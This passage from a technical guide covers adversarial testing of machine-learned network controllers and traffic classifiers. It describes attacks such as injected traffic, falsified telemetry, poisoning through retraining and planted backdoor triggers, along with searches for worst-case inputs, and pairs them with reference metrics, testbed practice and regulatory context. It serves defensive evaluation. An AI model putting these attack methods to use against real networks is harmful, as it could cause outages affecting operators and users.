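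Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS with two kinds of attacker. One controls the sending computer and can delay a flow by up to 20 per cent of its duration, add up to 20 packets, and pad up to 20 per cent of the existing ones. The other controls a device on the path and can only delay packets. Over three tasks and four kinds of model, PANTS fooled the classifier on a median of 35 per cent of the original samples, compared with 20 per cent for Amoeba, an attack based on reinforcement learning.

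The difference was much larger when the attacker on the path targeted classifiers that estimate the resolution of video calls. Amoeba succeeded about 0.3 per cent of the time and PANTS 37 per cent. A tester using only Amoeba would have concluded that this attacker was almost harmless.

PANTS needs full access to the model, but keeping the model secret would give an operator limited protection. On one task, inputs designed to fool one kind of model usually had a success rate above 50% against a different kind. Tests should therefore include an attacker who knows the weights and one who develops attacks on a substitute model.

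In traffic engineering, the conditions on injected traffic are short enough to write out. Let $D_{ij}$ be the ordinary demand from site $i$ to site $j$, and let $a_{ij}$ be the traffic that the attacker adds. The demand during the attack is then

$$D'_{ij}=D_{ij}+a_{ij},\qquad 0\le a_{ij}\le b_{ij},\qquad \sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\le B$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the most traffic the attacker can send between sites $i$ and $j$, which is zero wherever the attacker has no machines, and $B$ is the attacker's total limit. The extra traffic has to appear both in the controller's measurements and on the links. A program that adds it only to the measurements is testing falsified telemetry instead.

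A simulation with five-minute steps would miss most of the congestion from a short burst. If switches report averages over five minutes, a one-minute burst of 5 Gb/s appears in the traffic matrix as 1 Gb/s, but the links still have to carry 5 Gb/s during that minute.

### Separating the two kinds of damage

To find out how much of an attack's harm comes from the controller, compare its MLU with the lowest possible MLU for the same traffic. Let $M$ be the MLU that the controller produces and $M^*$ the lowest possible one, with the subscript $0$ for before the attack and $a$ for during it. Then

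$$\text{direct damage}=M^*_a-M^*_0,\qquad \text{control-caused damage}=M_a-M^*_a$$

Even perfect routing would leave the direct damage. The control-caused damage is the controller's regret during the attack.

The invented network from earlier has two parallel links with capacities of 10 and 5 Gb/s, and it carries 12 Gb/s. Suppose a learned controller normally finds the best split, 8 and 4. An attacker then injects 0.5 Gb/s of traffic, and the controller responds with a split of 7 and 5.5. In a separate attack, falsified telemetry leads the controller to split the original 12 Gb/s evenly. The table also shows a fixed rule that always sends two thirds of the traffic to the larger link.

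| Invented case | Load on the two links, Gb/s | Actual MLU | Best MLU | Direct damage | Control-caused damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, no attack | 8 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned controller, injected traffic | 7 and 5.5 | 1.10 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| Learned controller, falsified telemetry | 6 and 6 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fixed split, injected traffic | 8.33 and 4.17 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0 |

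The injected traffic fits easily within the network's spare capacity of 3 Gb/s. It causes losses only because the learned controller puts too much traffic on the smaller link. The fixed split avoids these losses because the attacker's traffic cannot change it.

The fixed split looks better here than it would in a network where many demands compete for the same links. In such a network, it usually wastes capacity under normal traffic, so the tester should report its MLU both under normal traffic and under attack.

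A learned controller usually has some regret before the attack. If this one had been running at an MLU of 0.85 instead of 0.80, then 0.05 of the 0.267 regret would already have been there, and the attack would have added about 0.217.

Some of the regret may come from reacting late, which affects conventional controllers too. A second useful reference is therefore the conventional controller that the operator would otherwise run, with the same measurements and its own normal delay. A third is random traffic with the same budget as the planned attack. If random bursts do as much harm as the planned attack, the controller has a general weakness that an attacker can exploit without special knowledge.

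### Running the attack in a closed loop

A controller's decisions change what it measures next, so the tester has to run the whole sequence instead of attacking one input at a time. Otherwise, the attack can create measurements that no real queue could produce. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* gives the example of a standard attack on Sage's 69 inputs, which can raise the delivery rate and the loss rate together, as if the link were uncongested while its queue dropped large numbers of packets.

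That paper, which Jin and Apostolaki also worked on, explains why a solver like the one in PANTS isn't enough for a controller. To check that a whole sequence of measurements is possible, a tester would have to model or run everything that connects the controller's actions to its later inputs. The paper's search therefore changes the network's conditions and lets the network produce the measurements. The operator sets limits on those conditions, such as a maximum packet loss of 0.01 per cent or a maximum rate of change in capacity.

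Once links overload, traffic engineering needs a closed-loop test, in which senders react to loss. In the two-link example, the smaller link receives 5.5 Gb/s but can carry only 5. The rest waits or gets lost, and many senders slow down in response. The next traffic matrix may then show less traffic than people are trying to send, so the controller may treat its bad split as adequate. Replaying recorded matrices doesn't reproduce this effect, so at least the most harmful attacks need a closed-loop run.

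The attacker should also be part of the loop. At each step, the attacking program may use only what the attacker it simulates could have observed by then, as in the capacity-forecasting experiment on mobile cells.

### Carrying the attack through retraining

If the operator retrains on live traffic, the test should cover at least one retraining cycle. The injected packets have to go through the same sampling, aggregation and filtering as all other traffic before they reach the training records.

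The tester then trains one set of models on the attacked records and another on the same records without the attack. Each set needs several models that start from different random weights, because two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different controllers, and that variation could look like poisoning or hide it. The tester runs both sets on ordinary traffic, on the attack that worked before retraining, and on any trigger the attacker tried to teach.

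To estimate how often the operator would miss a backdoor, a separate team can plant known triggers in some copies of the model and leave others clean. The staff who approve new models then try to identify the copies with backdoors. The same exercise tests how well the operator checks models bought from suppliers.

### Attacking the defended system

Jin and Apostolaki hardened classifiers by adding misleading examples to the training data, then attacked them again with three tools. The BAP attack trains a neural network to generate changes to each packet.

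| Source of the added examples | Improvement against PANTS | Improvement against Amoeba | Improvement against BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 58% | 50% | 51% |
| Amoeba | 21% | 37% | 8% |

The classifiers hardened with Amoeba's examples improved most against Amoeba and hardly at all against BAP. Any test of a defence should therefore include an attack method that was not used to build that defence.

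Jin and Apostolaki also tested attackers with higher limits. One classifier, hardened against the attacker at the sending computer, was still 72 per cent more robust than the original against an attacker with twice the limits who could also split packets. But all three tools could still fool some hardened classifiers, and Jin and Apostolaki don't claim that hardening stops every attack.

*CCLab* reports that retraining Orca on difficult traces raised its bandwidth use under adversarial conditions from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent, with little change under normal ones. The retrained Orca should then be tested with a new search, because the gain is reliable protection only if that search can't find other traces that are just as harmful.

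An adaptive attacker knows the guard's measurements, thresholds and switching rules, and may try either to avoid triggering the guard or to trigger it on purpose. The tester should try both, then repair what fails and search for attacks again with the same effort. This may take several rounds. If the last round still finds worse attacks than the previous round did, the tester has no basis for saying how bad the worst attack is.

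### Detection and recovery

An attack that staff stop in a minute does much less harm than one that lasts all day. The tester should therefore record the time from the first harm to the alarm, the harm done before the alarm, the time until service returns to normal, and the number of false alarms on ordinary traffic.

In the two-link example, injected traffic overloads the smaller link by 0.5 Gb/s. If the alarm takes three five-minute cycles to go off and senders don't slow down, the excess reaches 450 gigabits, or about 56 gigabytes. Staff would also need to find the cause, because adding capacity or restarting the controller might not stop the attack.

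The false-alarm rate that staff can tolerate depends on how often the controller acts. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of decisions, it raises about three false alarms a day for a controller that acts every five minutes, and 864 a day for an xApp that acts once a second. The ordinary test cases should include genuine surges and link failures, because a detector is most likely to mistake these for an attack.

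### Simulation, testbed or live network

Most of this work can and should happen away from customers.

| Part of the evaluation | Where to run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for harmful traffic and comparing references | Simulation or recorded traffic | A search may need many thousands of attempts |
| Confirming the worst attacks | Hardware testbed with real switches and senders | Simulations simplify sampling, queues and the delay in installing routes |
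| Retraining and planted triggers | A separate copy of the training system | Poisoned records and models must never reach the live controller |
| Falsified telemetry and attacks on guards | Simulation, then testbed | A successful attack could cause an outage |
| False alarms | Live network, with the guard only recording what it would have done | Only live traffic includes all the operator's real surges and faults |
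| Detection and recovery | Testbed, then a restricted live trial | The result depends on staff and on the tools they normally use |

Congestion control is easier to test than traffic engineering because an emulator can run real controllers and send real packets on one computer. *CCLab* does this with Mahimahi, an emulator that varies a link's capacity according to a recorded or generated trace.

A restricted live trial should use only the operator's own machines, on links with enough spare capacity to absorb the worst result seen in the testbed. The injected traffic should have a limit enforced outside the controller, and an engineer should be ready to restore the old routes. The staff whose response is under test shouldn't know when the attack will start. Radio interference should be tested only in an emulator or a shielded laboratory, since transmitting it elsewhere is illegal in most countries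 and could affect emergency calls.

### Why a failed attack does not prove security

A failed attack may only mean that the search was too weak. Against the same classifiers, for example, Amoeba had a success rate of 0.3 per cent and PANTS had one of 37 per cent.

Random testing can support a limited statistical claim. If 300 randomly drawn attacks all fail, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of attacks drawn in the same way would succeed. But attackers don't choose at random, and they can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried at each of the controller's 288 daily decisions would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once that day.

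Trying every possible attack is realistic only when the attacker's abilities are very limited. Suppose an attacker can send between 0 and 1 Gb/s between one pair of sites, and the tester tries 11 rates, spaced 0.1 Gb/s apart. DOTE reads 12 traffic matrices at a time, so there are $11^{12}$ patterns, or about 3 trillion. At a million patterns per second, the test would take 36 days. Adding a second pair of sites would raise the time to about 300 billion years. Even the 36-day test covers only one background of ordinary traffic and skips the rates between steps.

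A hard limit outside the model can justify a much stronger claim. In the two-link example, suppose the software that installs routes refuses any split that sends less than 20 or more than 40 per cent of the traffic to the smaller link. If total traffic never exceeds 12.5 Gb/s, the smaller link gets at most 5 Gb/s and the larger one at most 10, so neither can overload, whatever measurements reach the model. The software would refuse both harmful splits in the earlier table, which send 44 and 50 per cent to the smaller link.

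The claim holds only while total traffic stays within the limit, both links keep their full capacity, and the attacker can't alter the software that installs the routes. Engineers can check all three conditions without understanding the neural network. In a large network, though, limits that guarantee safety after every likely link failure are harder to find, and tight limits would remove some of the benefit of a learned controller.

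The claim also covers only overload, not eavesdropping or regret that leaves both links below capacity.

### A one-page report

A reader should be able to tell from one page what the tester tried, what happened and what remains unknown.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| System | Network, model version, training dates, guards and fallback |
| Harms | Each harm, how the tester measured it, and the level the operator accepts |
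| Attackers | Machines, links, sensors or records held; traffic limit; knowledge; time and attempts |
| Realisable inputs | Rules that every input obeyed, and which attacks the tester confirmed with real packets |
| References | Best possible result, conventional controller, and random inputs with the same budget |
| Search | Methods, number of attempts, computing time and number of separate runs |
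| Damage | Median, range and worst result; direct and control-caused parts; regret before the attack |
| Retraining | Number of cycles, share of records affected, and results on ordinary traffic and on triggers |
| Adaptive attacks | What the attacker knew about each defence, and results before and after each repair |
| Detection and recovery | Time to alarm, harm before the alarm, time to recover, and false alarms per day |
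| Failed and invalid runs | Attacks that did nothing, crashes, and results that changed when repeated |
| Not tested | Attackers, inputs and network states left out, with reasons |
| Claim | One sentence with its limits, and the changes that would make it out of date |

The tester should measure the worst result again in a fresh set of runs, as in the search on Linux congestion controllers, and report how much the results varied between separate searches. If one search finds damage of 0.05 and the next finds 0.30, a third might well find something worse.

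For the learned controller in the two-link example, the tester might claim that an attacker who adds 0.5 Gb/s to 12 Gb/s of ordinary traffic can raise the MLU to at least 1.10. The tester should not claim that 1.10 is the maximum unless a hard limit or a proof rules out anything higher. Retraining, a new link or a changed guard would make the claim outdated, so the tester should keep the successful attacks and rerun them after each such change.

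### NIST's taxonomy and O-RAN security work

Official guidance covers parts of this procedure. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This makes it a good checklist for choosing which attackers to test against. For example, it distinguishes control of the training data from control of the model, and it treats supply-chain attacks separately.

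The taxonomy covers far more than networks, and some of its categories don't fit them well. It describes evasion attacks as changes that keep an input similar to the original, but an attacker who floods the path between two sites that usually exchange little traffic doesn't need to keep the input similar. Its privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data, so a tester has to add the separate harm of diverting users' traffic to a link where someone can read it.

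NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI leaves conventional attacks on the underlying platform to other taxonomies. An evaluation of falsified telemetry needs to cover both kinds of attack, because the attacker may have to break into a router before misleading the model. NIST's guidance is voluntary and doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. NIST also warns that most defences against attacks on AI are based on experience rather than proof, and may fail against new methods.

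The security working group of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind O-RAN, publishes threat analyses, security requirements and test specifications. These documents identify the interfaces, applications and suppliers an attacker might use more specifically than NIST's taxonomy does. Much of the testing covers conventional protections, such as authentication, encryption and resistance to malformed messages.

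Such tests are necessary for an xApp because they check whether an attacker can alter a shared database or impersonate another application. They don't measure what the xApp's model does when genuine phones send misleading but correctly authenticated reports. An operator could use the alliance's threat analysis to choose which attackers to consider and its tests to check the interfaces, then add the closed-loop attacks, references and retraining described here.

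### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned training data, model tampering and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article also mentions backup systems and the risk that a system that keeps learning will be influenced by its own earlier outputs.

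These requirements match several parts of the evaluation, especially retraining, fallback and adaptive attacks. But the article doesn't specify how much traffic to give an attacker, which reference to use or how much damage is acceptable. A developer could use the one-page report as part of the evidence, though it would not prove compliance by itself.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

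A network optimiser isn't automatically high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

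A controller that balances traffic for speed or cost is probably not high-risk on this basis, because it runs the network and has no separate protective role. The case is less clear if an operator relies on the controller to keep emergency calls working, because the Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people. That operator would need to get legal advice and check the European Commission's classification guidelines, which Tech Jack Solutions described as a draft in May 2026.

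A controller built into radio equipment could instead come under the product rules if it serves as a safety component and the equipment requires an outside assessment.

Under the Act's transitional rule, high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. Routine retraining of the same model on new traffic may not count as such a change, even though it can alter the controller's behaviour and invalidate the results of an earlier security test.
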